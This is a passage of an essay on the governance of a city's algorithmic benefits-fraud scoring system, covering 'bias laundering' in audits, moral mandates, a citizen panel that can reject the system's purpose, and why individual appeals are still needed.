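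However, some of the worst faults are in what a system is designed to do. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) discusses the US health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have approved it.

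Ragnedda and Ruiu call the wider danger *bias laundering*. An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, turns it into a technical target, and then presents the audit's approval as if it also covered that choice. They want auditors to ask who chose the goal, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. They also want to know who controls the system, who gains from it, who is harmed by its errors and whether people can contest the results. They think affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before it is deployed.

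Restricting the discussion to errors may also fail to win people over. MacCoun describes Linda Skitka's research on *moral mandates*, strong convictions that a particular result is right or wrong. In one study, people who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence thought a conviction was unfair however fair the trial had been. Similarly, reducing the error rate from 2% to 1% will probably not change the mind of a claimant who believes it is wrong to treat poor people as suspects. Park writes that participation can't fix an inherently harmful product.

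Participants should be able to reject the system's purpose, but not to decide it alone. The city could keep monthly meetings for faults and hold a hearing on the purpose before each contract renewal. Claimants and the benefits office would present evidence, and the council would decide. The options should include doing without a score, for example by checking claims at random or spending the money on help with the forms. If the council kept the system, participants who still objected could go on testing it without anyone counting their work as consent.

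### Why claimants still need an individual appeal

Claimants still need the city's appeals office even if the panel is well run, because the panel deals with patterns and an individual can suffer an error that isn't part of one. The city could be tempted to close the office on the grounds that claimants already have a say. But even if ignoring question 14 prevented 96 wrongful investigations a year, the city would still wrongly investigate about 1,904 people. One of them might have been confused with someone of the same name, and lowering the citywide error rate would not restore that person's payments.

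The claimant also has evidence that the panel lacks, such as a tenancy agreement or a letter from an employer. An appeal lets them present it to someone who decides their case, which is process control in Thibaut and Walker's original sense. A panel of thirty strangers can't do this for them, and shouldn't read their medical or family records to try. Most claimants never chose the panel's members or authorised them to give up any rights on their behalf.

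The city should not use the panel's approval of a rule against an individual, though it may be tempted to. Suppose the members agreed that two large bank deposits in a month should raise a person's score, and a claimant shows that both were loans from a sister. The panel's vote is not evidence about those deposits, so the official who hears the appeal should be free to decide that the rule worked as intended but gave the wrong result in this case.

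Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to check that people can get the relevant information, challenge the data, reach a responsible human decision-maker and receive a remedy in time. EU law gives claimants some of these rights, but a right to an explanation is of little use if the person explaining the decision can't change it. People who committed fraud also need a way to appeal, since the city may have overstated the amount or imposed too harsh a penalty.

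Appeals can't replace the panel either. Many people never appeal, and an official who corrects one form at a time may not notice that twenty people misread the same question. The appeals office could send the panel a quarterly count of successful appeals and the reasons for them, without names, so that the panel can look for a common cause. Claimants who win an appeal should still be paid promptly, without waiting for the panel's next meeting.
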